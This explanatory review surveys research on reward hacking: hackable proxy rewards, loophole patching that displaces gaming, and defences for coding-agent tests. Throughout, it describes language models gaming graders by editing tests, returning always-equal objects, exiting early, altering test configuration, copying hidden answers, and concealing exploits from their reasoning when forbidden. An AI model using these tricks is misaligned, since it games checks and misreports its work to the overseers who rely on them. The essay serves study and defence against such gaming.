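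In *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023) measured how often training on a flawed proxy makes things worse. They optimised proxies with increasing strength in small artificial worlds such as grids and trees, and the true reward rose at first and then fell in 19.3 per cent of 30,400 cases. By Theorem 1, a non-trivial proxy in these worlds is hackable unless it is equivalent to the true reward, so hackable proxies were far more common than falls in the true reward. The percentage is weak evidence about proxies that people write, because Karwowski and colleagues made theirs by blending the true reward with a random one.

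They explain the falls in true reward with the same geometry of visit counts. As long as training can move freely, optimizing a proxy that points roughly the same way as the true reward increases both. When training reaches the edge of the possible visit counts, it has to follow that edge, and the true reward may fall along it. Restricting the policies adds new edges. This never creates a bad pair, but it can change which pairs training encounters.

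Karwowski and colleagues also tested a rule for stopping training early, which requires an upper limit on the angle between the proxy and the true reward, treated as directions in the space of visit counts. Training stops when continuing could reduce any possible true reward within that angle of the proxy. The rule prevented every fall in true reward in their experiments, but it lost between 10 and 44 per cent of the reward on average, depending on the size and type of world.

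A designer may also want to know how much the true reward could fall. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) compare the trained policy with an existing base policy. They call a reward a proxy only if it correlates with the true reward under the base policy's behaviour, and they call the result of training on it reward hacking only if the trained policy earns less true reward than the base policy. In their traffic example, higher average speed goes with shorter journeys when cars drive much as people do. But Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues note that a learner rewarded for average speed could block motorway on-ramps.

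Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, derive a limit on the loss. Let r be the correlation under the base policy, and measure both rewards in standard deviations under that policy. Let m be the rise in the proxy reward, and let D measure how much the visit counts have changed. (D is the average squared proportional change, weighted by the base policy's visits.) The change in true reward is then at least

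rm − √(1 − r²) × √(D − m²).

The first term is the gain from the part of the true reward that the proxy tracks. The second is the most that the untracked part could lose, given how far behaviour has moved. With r = 0.8, m = 1 and D = 2, the true reward must rise by at least 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2. If the agent changes its behaviour more (D = 5) to get the same proxy gain, the lower bound becomes 0.8 − 1.2 = −0.4, and the true reward may fall.

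The formula applies only if the new policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. Otherwise, the correlation provides no information and the possible loss has no limit. A designer could therefore permit only policies close to the base policy. These would usually still include bad pairs, but the possible loss would be limited.

In Osei's grid, each piece of dirt that disappears from the sensor's view has reached the bin, lies under a rug, or is still in the robot's hands when the episode ends. The rise in the proxy therefore equals the true reward plus the number of pieces covered or never delivered. If the designer allows at most K such pieces per episode, the true reward is at most K below the rise in the proxy.

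Without the rug action, the carrying limit makes K equal to 1. On this fixed map, the proxy is then unhackable as long as the robot never randomises. A policy that delivers fewer pieces than another can gain at most one proxy point by holding a piece at the end, so it can tie on the proxy but cannot win. Randomising creates a bad pair again. Delivering two or three pieces with equal probability averages 2.5 on both measures, while delivering two and holding a third scores 3 on the proxy and 2 on the true reward. The designer may still find a gap of at most one piece acceptable.

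### Which restrictions leave an open set?

Most restrictions that designers use with learning agents leave an open set of policies, at least among the actions that remain.

| Restriction | Does it leave an open set? |
|---|---|
| A fixed list of policies, with no mixing | No |
| Any policy that never randomises | No |
| Any policy that takes one action at least 99% of the time in each state | Yes |
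| A limit on average cost | Yes, if some policy costs less than the limit |
| Closeness to a base policy that sometimes takes every action | Yes |
| A banned action or a shield | Yes, among the remaining actions |
| A few adjustable settings | Usually not |

On the nine-cell grid, the shield gives some moves zero probability, so the permitted policies do not contain an open set of the original policies. But the drone can still randomise wherever the shield leaves it two or more moves. If the designer treats the shield as part of the world, Theorem 1 applies to that smaller world.

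A smaller set of permitted policies can still help, because the proxy has fewer policies to rank. Suppose its only flaw is a bonus for entering the forbidden cell. Once the shield makes that cell unreachable, the proxy is equivalent to the true reward, even for a drone that randomises. If the proxy also gives too much reward for hovering in a safe corner, the shield doesn't correct that. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) makes the general point that an agent can meet every safety constraint and still hack a misspecified reward. To make the reward safe, the designer has to restrict the behaviour to which it assigns the wrong value, and that behaviour may not be dangerous. Laidlaw and colleagues object that constraints simply move the difficulty from designing a reward to designing the constraints.

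Theorem 1 does not cover a family of policies with only a few adjustable settings. The robotic fish, for example, could choose only the shape and frequency of its stroke. Such a family can contain infinitely many policies without containing an open set, and Skalse and colleagues show that sets of this kind may or may not allow useful unhackable proxies. Their theorems also assume finite numbers of states and actions, so they do not apply directly to a robot swimming in water.

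A fixed list escapes Theorem 1 only if the agent cannot mix the policies on it. As with a cost budget, switching policies between episodes has the same effect as randomising, so the designer must make the agent settle on one policy to keep the list effectively finite. Checking that the proxy is unhackable on the list also requires knowing how well each policy really does. If the list is short enough for the designer to measure this directly, they can pick the best policy without the proxy.

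## Does closing one loophole remove the gaming or move it?

Few designers can measure every policy they permit. More often, they catch an agent gaming its reward, forbid that behavior, and let the agent continue. The agent may then do the task properly, or it may find another way to score without doing the task (displacement). Experiments have produced both outcomes.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

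An agent that games its reward has usually found a plan that scores higher than the intended one. Banning that plan doesn't change the scores of the others, so the agent moves to the next best. Plans that resemble the banned one often score well for the same reason, so the next best is likely to be a close variant that the ban doesn't cover. This argument takes its name from *Nearest unblocked strategy*, an entry in Arbital, an online reference work that covers AI alignment.

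The entry describes a hypothetical AI whose goal is human happiness. At first it tells jokes and helps people take out their rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it considers giving people heroin, so its programmers add a large penalty for that. It then plans to use cocaine instead. When they penalise every drug on the prohibited list, it plans to invent a new one. Further patches lead it to pay humans to administer heroin, and then to advertise the drug so that people take it voluntarily. The patches seem to work until the AI can think of more options.

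Suppose an agent can game a test in four ways, which earn 100, 99, 98 and 97 points, while honest work earns 80. Banning the first lowers the agent's score by one point but does not reduce the gaming, because the agent switches to the second. Honest work becomes the best plan only when the designer closes all four loopholes or changes the scoring so that none earns more than 80. In Osei's cleaning grid, a single ban was enough because no remaining trick could beat honest work.

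The argument has three premises. First, the system searches for plans by what they achieve, so blocking one plan leads it to others with the same effect. Second, there are too many possible plans for anyone to check, which is true for an agent with a shell but not for the drone on the nine-cell grid. Third, the designer cannot define exactly what is valuable. This premise is false for chess, where a programmer may not know which moves are good but can define checkmate exactly, so a chess program does not need an endless series of patches.

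Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, accepted most of this reasoning in a comment on the entry, but he thought people were unlikely to build a system that maximises a stated goal minus a list of improvised penalties, because that design looked hopeless for many other reasons. The reply was that the designs Christiano preferred would probably also end up maximising something over a wide range of options. Developers of coding agents have since trained models to maximise a test score, removing exploits as they find them, which is close to the design he thought unlikely.

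Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko provided an early example of gaming that moved from one loophole to another. Lenat used it to design fleets for a naval wargame. One design kept warships behind the battle as fuel tenders and swapped them with damaged ships. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 to slow such swaps. By Lenat's account, the changes opened more loopholes than they closed. One new loophole made it advantageous for a damaged ship to sink itself rather than reduce the fleet's agility.

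A designer could instead treat the patches as examples and have the agent learn what they have in common. Suppose residents complain when a delivery drone flies low over one school, and then over another. The drone could learn to keep away from all schools, and perhaps playgrounds too. This partly answers the argument, because nobody has to list every variant. But the examples may fit more than one rule. "Don't fly low over children" fits them, and so does "don't fly low where people complain", which would let the drone disturb any school that doesn't complain. If the wrong rule is simpler, the agent may well learn it.

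### Closing two routes out of three

In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026) studied where gaming goes when a loophole closes. They trained a language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct, on programming problems with known flaws in the tests. The proxy reward was the share of an incomplete set of tests that the model's program passed, and a complete set measured the true reward. They counted a program as gaming if it scored at least 80 per cent on the incomplete tests but under 10 per cent on the complete ones.

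The model could game the incomplete tests in three ways. It could return an object that counts as equal to anything, so every comparison with the right answer would succeed. It could stop the program before the tests could fail. Or it could add a configuration file that changes how the testing software behaves. By step 164 of training, it was gaming the tests in 25% of its attempts, and the rate eventually levelled off near 65%.

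At about step 180, when the rate was 0.40, Beigi and colleagues made copies of the model and continued training them under different rewards, without telling the model that anything had changed. They closed two of the routes for three of the copies. The table gives the rate of gaming by the remaining route 60 steps later.

| Route left open | Rate of gaming by that route |
|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 0.61 |
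| Configuration file | 0.54 |
| Early exit | 0.49 |

In each copy, the open route accounted for 85 to 91 per cent of all gaming. Every rate in the table is higher than the total gaming rate when the copies were made, and the highest is close to the rate the model reached with all three routes open. Closing two routes therefore mostly moved the gaming to the third.

Another copy was trained on the true reward, and its rate of gaming fell to 6% within 20 steps and later to 3%. After 80 steps, Beigi and colleagues switched this copy back to the flawed tests. Its rate of gaming reached 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time. The copy's extra programming practice may explain some of the difference, but it had clearly kept some of what it had learned about the tests.

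They also measured that knowledge directly by showing the model programs that passed the incomplete tests but failed the complete ones. They asked whether each program was correct, whether a limited test would accept it, and how it might pass without solving the problem. When they made the copies, the model gave clear, specific answers to all three questions for about 74% of the programs. That share barely changed in the copy trained on the true reward, and fell to about 15% only in a copy that received random rewards.

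The reported result for the copy with all three routes closed is this same score, which ended at 0.73. The model could still recognise and explain the exploits, but the score does not measure how often it gamed the tests. It is unclear whether closing every known route would have ended the gaming or led the model to find a fourth. The experiment also used only one kind of task, with exploits the researchers already knew about.

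Gaming can stop and then return even if nobody changes the reward. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) describes models that could rewrite the tests for their own programs. In roughly the first ten steps of training, the models often rewrote the tests, but their programs usually failed the new tests too. They then tried to solve the problems legitimately, but earned little reward. Someone who looked only at this phase might have concluded that the gaming was over. From about step 25, however, the models began rewriting tests again, using a different method that worked.

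### Which route a learner takes next

When a learner's usual exploit stops working, the learner does not necessarily switch to the one that looks most similar. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, studied language models that learn mathematics by having another language model, the judge, grade their answers. Some judges accept a lone "{" or the words "Thought process:" as a correct answer. Such an answer can earn reward only if the learner writes it and the judge accepts it, so Lyu and colleagues multiplied the two probabilities and called the result the answer's exposure.

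Suppose a learner gives 256 answers at each training step. If it writes "{" 2 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 60 per cent of those answers, "{" earns about three rewards per step. If it writes "Thought process:" 0.5 per cent of the time and the judge accepts 90 per cent of those, the phrase earns only about one. Training will probably reinforce "{" first, even though the phrase fools the judge more often when it is used.

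The researchers planted 14 such patterns in a small model at different rates and trained it against seven judges. Gaming took hold in 12 of the main runs, and each time it began with the pattern with the highest exposure. The judge's acceptance rate alone would have predicted the starting pattern in only six of those runs.

They then simulated a patch by repeating four runs with a rule that rejected one pattern. Another pattern took hold in all four. Exposure predicted which one in three runs, while the acceptance rate alone predicted it in none. In these runs, the next exploit depended on what the learner already tended to write and what the judge accepted, and much less on resemblance to the blocked pattern.

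Without the planted patterns, these flaws were almost harmless. Only 19 of the original model's 174,760 answers fitted any of the 14 patterns, and no gaming took hold in 300 steps of training. In most runs, planted patterns made up about a quarter of the examples used to prepare the model, far more than a developer would normally have. But Lyu and colleagues also ran six tests in which they planted only two patterns, in 3 to 3.8 per cent of the examples, and exposure predicted the first exploit in all six.

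Two patches that remove the same number of errors can have very different effects. *Wrong the Same Way* (2026) compares a patch that removes one wrong answer accepted on every problem with a patch that removes a different wrong answer on each problem. The two would score the same in an audit that counts errors. But removing the shared error could help far more after further training, because a learner that discovers it on one problem can use it on all the others. This sharing accounted for an estimated 32 points of the difference between the patches at the higher of two learning rates, but only 2 points at the lower rate, and those 2 could be due to chance.

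### A new patch after every exploit

Patching can also continue for as long as training does. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) built SocioHack, a collection of 72 simulated settings in which a model writes plans for scoring well under a set of regulations. For 32 settings, they took real regulations and removed amendments that had closed known loopholes. They invented another 20 settings and planted loopholes in them, then made the last 20 by rewriting those to take place in imaginary worlds. The instructions never asked the model to look for loopholes.

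After each round of training, another language model turned every successful exploit into a written rule and added it to the instructions. Plans that broke any of these rules earned nothing. Over ten rounds, the trained model found 61 per cent of the loopholes that the real amendments had closed. In one setting, it played a traveller who earned points for saving money on flights. It recommended booking a cheaper ticket to a more distant city, getting off at the stopover, and taking only hand luggage, because a checked bag would go on to the final destination.

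Liu and colleagues extended five of the settings to 100 rounds. The model kept finding loopholes, with totals ranging from 12 under a basketball league's salary cap to 65 in airline ticketing. But it reached its best score within the first 12 rounds in three settings and by round 50 in the other two. In the last round, none of its plans passed in four settings, and 17 per cent passed in the fifth. The patches therefore made gaming harder and less rewarding, though new exploits kept appearing.

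Many patches addressed only the visible part of an exploit. In the drug patent and credit card settings, later plans used the same trick but adapted it to the wording of the new rules. Even when Liu and colleagues multiplied the penalties for bad outcomes by up to 20, the model still found most of the loopholes, though it took longer to find the first one.

A patch can also remove several exploits at once if they depend on the same gap. In a separate test, the researchers pooled the exploits from several search methods and closed the most common loophole in each of five rounds, applying each patch to the whole pool. Fewer exploits survived as the patches built up. Many of those from an evolutionary search had looked independent but failed quickly, while those from reinforcement learning lasted longer.

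All these results depend on a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, as the simulator. It interpreted each plan, predicted its consequences, scored it, wrote the patches and matched plans to real loopholes. People accepted about 90 per cent of a sample of its interpretations and agreed with 93 of 100 of its matches. This suggests that it interpreted the plans sensibly, but it doesn't show that a real airline or regulator would respond as it predicted. A careful regulator might also write better patches. Liu and colleagues therefore present their results as evidence for a mechanism, not as an estimate of real damage.

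Developers of coding agents now search for the next exploit. *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) uses three language models: one tries to cheat a test, another patches the test, and a third checks that an honest solution still passes. Each patch forces the first model to use exploits it had not shown before. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a similar search of its training tasks, which found many exploits that the existing clean-up did not cover.

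There can be many loopholes to close. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (2026) reports an audit of 1,860 tasks from five benchmarks for command-line agents. Three leading models cheated on 22 per cent of the tasks, often finding several ways to cheat on the same one. They were told to cheat, so the figure shows how many tasks have loopholes but not how often an agent would use them unprompted.

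### Where hardening worked

The best evidence that closing loopholes can remove gaming comes from agents that were not trained any further. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 language models a command line and tasks such as cleaning data, searching logs and speeding up a program. The standard version of each task left some shortcuts open, as many public tests do. One task asked for identifiers from a 50-megabyte log. OpenAI's o3 found the grader's own list in a folder and copied it. When Thaman removed the folder, o3 solved the task honestly.

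Thaman hardened the tasks in four ways. He kept the grader's files out of reach, randomised file names or added codes that had to appear in later steps, checked each step, and protected the grading software while making it stricter about what it accepted. Together, these changes cut the share of runs with an exploit from 6.5 to 0.8 per cent. The success rate only fell from 83.2 to 82.8 per cent, so the models could usually do the work without the shortcuts.

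The measurement could have missed gaming that had moved to a new exploit, because it relied on fixed rules for recognising exploits. An agent that switched to an unfamiliar trick might not have triggered them, and Thaman describes the reported rates as lower bounds. He checked 50 runs that the rules had not flagged and found no exploits. But that result is still consistent with exploits in nearly 6 per cent of unflagged runs, a rate about as large as the whole reduction. Most of the gaming probably disappeared, but this check alone cannot confirm it.

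Restrictions did less when agents could not succeed honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) built *ImpossibleBench* by altering the tests in existing coding tasks to contradict the written instructions. They told agents to follow the instructions and counted any pass as cheating. On 349 tasks whose tests contradicted each other, GPT-5 cheated 54 per cent of the time when it could edit the tests. It cheated 76 per cent of the time on a version where a single test expected the wrong answer.

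The agents cheated by editing the tests, making comparisons always succeed, writing programs that gave different answers when called again, or adding special cases for the exact tests. On the contradictory tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder edited the tests in more than 79 per cent of their successful cheats. OpenAI models such as GPT-5 and o3 used each of the four methods more than 14 per cent of the time.

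Making the tests read-only blocked the first method but left the other three. This reduced but did not end cheating, with an especially large effect on Claude Opus 4.1, which had relied mainly on editing tests. The agents in CircumEval got around a read-only file in much the same way. A model that already used all four methods could have kept using the other three, so the remaining cheating does not necessarily mean that models switched methods. Hiding the tests altogether brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then did worse on the original, solvable tasks.

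Zhong and colleagues also let agents stop and ask for human help if they found an error in the task. This reduced GPT-5's cheating on the contradictory tasks from 54 to 9 per cent and o3's from 49 to 12 per cent, although both models could still edit the tests. The effect on Claude Opus 4.1 was much smaller.

### Why the results differ

These experiments differ in several ways at once, so comparing their results cannot show which difference mattered.

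| Experiment | Did training continue? | Could the agent succeed honestly? | What did the fix address? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model, two routes closed | Yes | About half the time | Two of three known routes | Gaming moved to the third |
| Coding model, true reward | Yes | About half the time | The reward | Gaming almost stopped |
| Simulated regulations | Yes | Yes | Each exploit after its discovery | New exploits, mostly with lower scores |
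| Hardened agent tasks | No | Usually | Several kinds of route at once | Exploits fell by 88 per cent |
| Impossible tasks, read-only tests | No | Never | One of four methods | Cheating fell but continued |

Beigi and colleagues most directly compared closing loopholes with correcting the reward. They tried both fixes on the same model, starting from the same training step. After they closed two routes to gaming, the model still used the third at rates of 0.49 to 0.61, while correcting the reward reduced the gaming rate to 0.03. This also agrees with the theory of hackable rewards, since a correct reward never ranks gaming above better work. However, they could correct the reward only because they had a complete set of tests, which a designer with a flawed proxy usually lacks.

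Lyu and colleagues tested whether gaming depends on how hard it is to succeed honestly. They ran 12 pairs of experiments that differed only in problem difficulty. In seven pairs, gaming took hold on the hard problems but not the easy ones, and the reverse never happened.

This is probably because the training method compares eight answers to the same problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. A fake answer has a weight of about 2.5 in training if it is the only one of the eight to earn a reward, but only about 0.5 if five correct answers earn it too. Training therefore reinforced tricks much less on easy problems, where more of the answers were correct.

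Thaman found a similar effect without any training. He made the honest solutions harder, raising their typical length from 12 steps to 23, and left the same exploits available. The exploit rate rose for all 13 models, for example from 11.8 to 19.6 per cent for o3 and from 0 to 1.8 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Some of the individual increases could be due to chance, but the overall pattern is unlikely to be.

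ImpossibleBench found the opposite relationship, with agents cheating more often on impossible versions of easy tasks than of hard ones. This need not contradict the other results, because honest work could not pass the tests at either difficulty. Harder tasks may only have made it more difficult to understand the software well enough to cheat.

But it is not enough that an honest solution exists. When Beigi and colleagues trained their model on the true reward, it solved nearly half the problems honestly, yet the copies with one route open still gamed the tests most of the time. An honest solution protects against displacement only if the agent can find it about as easily as an exploit and it scores at least as well.

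The evidence on how the number of open routes affects gaming is weaker. Beigi and colleagues varied which route stayed open but did not compare the rates of gaming with zero, one and two routes open. Thaman tested each of his four defences separately as well as together.

| Defence | Runs with an exploit |
|---|---|
| None | 6.5% |
| Random names or codes | 5.2% |
| Checks on each step | 4.4% |
| Less access to files | 4.1% |
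| Protected, stricter grading | 3.8% |
| All four | 0.8% |

The reductions from the four defences used separately add up to 8.5 percentage points, more than the 5.7 points that the defences achieved together. This suggests that the defences overlapped and that few agents switched routes when one was blocked, because widespread switching would have left each defence with little effect on its own. However, fixed rules for recognising exploits might have missed some agents that did switch.

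The idea that displacement depends on further training is plausible but mostly an inference. Training gives a model many attempts at the new limits and rewards the ones that get through. Liu and colleagues came closest to testing this by giving an untrained copy of their model the same number of attempts and a growing list of patches. In the settings based on real regulations, the untrained copy found 43 per cent of the known loopholes and the trained one found 61 per cent. In the imaginary worlds, they found 51 and 52 per cent, so the benefit of training was not consistent.

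A clean test would apply the same restriction to two copies of an agent that already games its reward, then continue training only one of them. None of these experiments did that. Thaman's low exploit rates come from models that had no chance to learn from the hardened tasks, and he expects such hardening to become less effective as models improve unless designers keep updating it.

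## How can a designer tell whether a restriction has worked?

A designer who blocks an exploit will usually see less of it, whether the agent has started doing the task properly or moved to another exploit. Physical limits have the same problem. A minimum dwell time reduces the number of switches even if the pump still overfills the vessel, and a safety margin can prevent overruns at one speed but not at a higher one.

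A better test has four steps:

1. Measure the intended outcome separately from the score the agent trains on.
2. Compare both measurements before and after the restriction.
3. Let the agent keep training or searching with the restriction in place, then measure again.
4. Look for behaviour outside the list of known exploits.

### One fall, three explanations

The numbers in this example are invented. A coding agent trains on a set of tests, and the designer uses separate hidden tests to find out which programs work. The agent passes the training tests on 80 per cent of tasks, but its programs work on only 60 per cent. On the 20 per cent where it passes without a working program, it has edited the test file. The designer locks the file and trains the agent further, and the agent then gets round the lock on only 1 per cent of tasks.

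| | Known exploit | Passes training tests | Program works | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lock | 20% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After, if the gaming moved | 1% | 80% | 60% | 20 points |
| After, if the agent fails where it used to cheat | 1% | 61% | 60% | 1 point |
| After, if honest work replaced the gaming | 1% | 80% | 79% | 1 point |

The known exploit falls from 20 to 1 per cent in all three cases. In the first, the agent now games the tests another way on 19 per cent of tasks, perhaps by storing the expected answers. The gap reveals this, but it doesn't distinguish an agent that has learned to do the work from one that has merely stopped cheating. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (Wahi, 2026) therefore recommends reporting both scores as well as the gap, which is meaningful only if the scores use the same scale.

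The comparison needs enough tasks. With only 50 in each measurement, a drop in the gap from 20 points to 10 could easily be chance. The comparison also needs a second copy of the agent that trains for the same time without the lock. If that copy's gap grew to 35 points while the restricted agent's gap stayed at 20, the lock would have prevented some gaming.

In a small comparison, Osei tested the cleaning robot before and after adding penalties for covering dirt and for ending an episode with an undelivered piece. The final policy covered no dirt, compared with two pieces before. Its proxy score was still 23, but it delivered two of the four pieces instead of none. It also picked up a piece that it never delivered, so a gap of one remained. The penalties may not explain all of the improvement, because the second robot also trained for longer and learned from demonstrations of proper cleaning.

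### Measuring the intended outcome

The true outcome is easy to measure when the researcher builds the flaw into the reward. For example, *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) uses multiple-choice questions, some with a hint. On the questions with a hint, the proxy reward goes to the hinted answer and the true reward goes to the correct one.

For ordinary software, *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) provides two sets of tests for each of 30 programming tasks. The agent can see one set, which tests individual features, such as joining tables or grouping rows in a database. The other set is hidden and combines those features, as a real user would. Agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but Claude Code's pass rate was 43 to 48 percentage points lower on the hidden ones. One agent wrote a 2,900-line "compiler" that looked up memorised test inputs.

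Zhao and colleagues count the whole gap as reward hacking. This is probably too broad, because an honest programmer can also build features that work separately but fail together, and because the weaker models had the larger gaps. The gap measures how far the visible score overstates the program's quality, but someone still has to read the code to find out why.

A separate measurement can also share a flaw with the training score. In *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026) trained models with a grader that had known flaws and audited them with a stricter one. Some programs also passed the stricter grader, mainly because they contained stored answers to the test cases and both graders used the same inputs. Wahi points out that new inputs can expose memorised answers but may miss a flaw in the grader, while a new grader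 can expose that flaw but may miss memorised answers. A designer may therefore need both new inputs and a new grader.

Measuring the true outcome also shows whether a remedy makes it worse. *Countdown-Code* (2026) compared ways to reduce gaming in a small language model. When the model lost reward for detected tampering, its true reward recovered and kept rising. Inoculation prompting, which permits or requests the exploit during training, lowered the true reward at first, and the reward only partly recovered.

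### Why the agent must keep optimising

A restriction may seem to work only because the agent has not searched for long. In a numerical example from Wahi, a system generates several answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. One answer in 200 earns the maximum proxy score of 1 but has a true value of only 0.1. Choosing the best of eight answers raises the average true value from 0.31 to 0.68, so a test that stopped there would suggest success. But choosing the best of 1,000 lowers the average to about 0.10, because the search nearly always finds one of these bad answers.

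Longer searches did not reliably help the coding agents in *SpecBench* either. As the agents revised their programs, the typical gap never disappeared, and the largest gaps often grew. Thaman's experiment did not subject the hardened tasks to further optimisation of this kind.

### Forbidding exploits during training

Hu and colleagues tested whether telling a model not to cheat still works when training rewards cheating. They trained four open models, with 7 to 14 billion parameters, for 500 steps on hard programming problems. The instructions described the same three exploits that Beigi and colleagues studied: an object that equals anything, an early exit and a configuration file. The instructions came in five versions, ranging from asking the model to use exploits to forbidding them.

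The prohibitions delayed and modestly reduced gaming, but all four models still learned to game the grader. Under every version, more programs passed the flawed grader as training continued, while almost none passed the strict one. The models could rarely solve these problems honestly, so obeying the prohibition meant giving up nearly all the reward for passing. A prohibition might work better on easier problems.

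Forbidding exploits also changed what some models wrote about them. With neutral instructions, the smallest model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, openly described the exploit in its reasoning in 97.7 per cent of confirmed cases. When the instructions forbade exploits, it never did so, leaving the exploit out of its reasoning in 78.4 per cent of cases and presenting it as legitimate in the rest. A designer who counted only open admissions would have concluded that the prohibition had stopped the exploits entirely. Gemma-3-12B still described its exploits openly in 88.6 per cent of cases under the prohibition.

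### Exploits that spread between agents

Testing each agent alone can miss gaming that starts when agents work together. In another experiment, Hu and colleagues trained models on invented documents about the testing software, then on programming problems with the flawed grader. The models learned to use exploits even though their instructions didn't mention any. The researchers then gave some of these models' passing programs to other models as examples, always from different tasks.

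Given ten examples from one such model, Claude Opus 4.7 used an exploit in 84.9 per cent of its programs and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 76.5 per cent. The rate was 17.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5 and 0.4 per cent for GPT-5.5. But when GPT-5.5 could revise its work after failing a test, it used an exploit in 24.9 per cent of the tasks it had failed at first. Exploits also spread through written plans, even though the models that wrote the plans had trained only as programmers.

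Whether an exploit spreads down a chain of agents depends partly on how often they succeed honestly. Suppose each agent sees k passing programs from the agent before it. Let θ be the chance that it uses the exploit when exactly one of those programs does, and let u be its success rate when none does. While exploits are rare, their share of passing programs changes at each step by a factor of about

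R = kθ/u.

With k = 5 and θ = 0.1, an agent that succeeds 80 per cent of the time has R = 0.625, so the exploit dies out. If the agent succeeds only 30 per cent of the time, R is about 1.7 and the exploit spreads, because fewer honest programs dilute it. In the experiments on hard tasks, exploits persisted or spread in several chains after the agent that introduced them had gone. Across nine chains of Gemini 3.1 Pro agents, the comments justifying the early-exit exploit also became more common and more persuasive.

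Separate reviewing agents reduced the number of exploits in the delivered programs. But most reviewers let more exploits through when they could see that a program had passed the flawed tests, and the strictest also rejected some genuine solutions.

### Searching beyond the known list

Comparing groups of runs might reveal exploits that are missing from a list of known ones. *Hodoscope* (2026) describes a tool that finds actions that are more common in one group than in another. When the tool compared GPT-5's work on ordinary coding tasks and on ImpossibleBench, it picked out test editing, special cases for particular tests and programs that kept hidden state. Researchers already knew about these methods, so the result shows that the tool can find exploits without a list, but not that it finds all of them. A designer could use it to compare runs from before and after a restriction was added.

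A designer can also plant a task whose official answer is deliberately wrong, which Wahi calls a canary. An agent that gives that answer may have seen the hidden answers, even if nobody knows how. A match calls for investigation but does not prove cheating, and an agent that exploits only some tasks may not exploit this one.

Zheng, Di and colleagues (2026), in *BenchShield*, instead modelled how a score can become untrustworthy. Their model divides an evaluation into stages: the system sets up the task, the agent works and hands over a result, the grader judges it, and the system records the reward and releases any feedback. The model is written in TLA+, a formal language for describing how systems change from step to step. It requires that:

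- the agent cannot see protected information
- the agent cannot change anything that belongs to the grader
- only declared files pass from the agent to the grader
- the reward comes from the grader
- crashes and other failures do not count as passes
- feedback and leftover files do not reveal protected information or affect later runs.

A program checks that no safe configuration of the model can break these rules and that an honest agent can still finish. Reviewers must still judge whether an accepted result is what the task's author wanted. The proof covers only the model, so BenchShield also records events during real runs to check that those runs follow the model.

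Zheng and colleagues labelled 456 runs by hand to find out how agents cheat, and found reward hacking in 314 of them, or 69 per cent. This figure doesn't estimate how often agents cheat, because of how the runs were chosen. The researchers selected them from more than 31,000 public runs, required complete records, and included exploits that other researchers had deliberately provoked. Most came from a single benchmark. If none of the remaining runs contained an exploit, the rate in the whole pool would be about 1 per cent, but nobody has checked how many did.

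The selected runs are more useful for showing when exploits happen. Agents usually did legitimate work first. The median first attempt at an exploit came 60 per cent of the way through a run, and the median first success came at 76 per cent. A designer can find an opening by inspecting the system beforehand, but can't learn that way whether an agent will use it. In one task, agents had to match customer records. One agent worked out the matches from the data and another downloaded the hidden answers. Both received full marks, and a designer who checked only the final file could not have told which agent had downloaded the answers.

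In a separate test, BenchShield used its records to identify 50 of 60 runs that followed known exploits. It was inconclusive on eight and found only an unused opening in the other two. It also wrongly flagged three of 50 honest agents whose tasks contained an opening. These results are weaker evidence of how well it detects unfamiliar exploits. In the hand-labelled runs, 43 per cent of the conditions that led to exploits did not fit the researchers' categories. One recurring case was a grader that ran code hidden in the file it was marking.

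Zheng and colleagues also estimated what standard restrictions would have prevented. For each of the first four rules in the list, running the grader in a separate environment would have closed the recorded routes in 82 to 95 per cent of the affected tasks. No restriction they considered would have stopped failures from counting as passes or fixed a grader that checked for the wrong thing. The estimate comes from tracing old runs, in which the agents never faced the restrictions, so it does not show how many would have found another route.

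### Giving agents a permitted way to report a problem

Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested a remedy that leaves the exploits available but gives the agent an escalation channel, a tool for reporting a faulty task to a person. Eight models from five developers attempted each of nine programming problems five times under every condition. All nine had faulty tests or checkers, most of which rejected valid answers. Gomez counted a run as gaming if the agent stored the expected answers or edited the test files, and used separate checkers to decide whether its solution was correct.

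| What the agent received | Runs with gaming | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing extra | 23.6% | 50.6% |
| A brief instruction not to game the tests | 16.9% | 50.3% |
| A reporting tool | 15.0% | 53.6% |
| A detailed written policy against gaming | 9.7% | 53.1% |
| The policy and the tool | 5.3% | 52.5% |

With both the policy and the tool, six of the eight models stopped gaming completely; only two Gemini models continued. The share of problems solved barely changed.

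The type of gaming matters too. Runs with stored answers fell from 50 to 4, while runs with edited test files fell from 35 to 15. Of the original 35 edits, 30 were fairly harmless because they accompanied a correct solution that the faulty checker might have rejected. Edits that made a wrong answer pass went from 2 to 3. Those numbers are too small to show an increase, but there is no sign that this most harmful kind of edit became rarer.

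The agents often knew about the faults without reporting them. Across all conditions, they mentioned a problem with the tests in their reasoning or code comments in 44 per cent of runs, but in only 12 per cent of submitted answers. They used the reporting tool in 16 per cent of runs when they had it alone and in 26 per cent when they also had the policy. In runs with the tool, reading the agents' reasoning and comments identified the actual fault 38 per cent of the time, and reading their reports as well raised this to 48 per cent.

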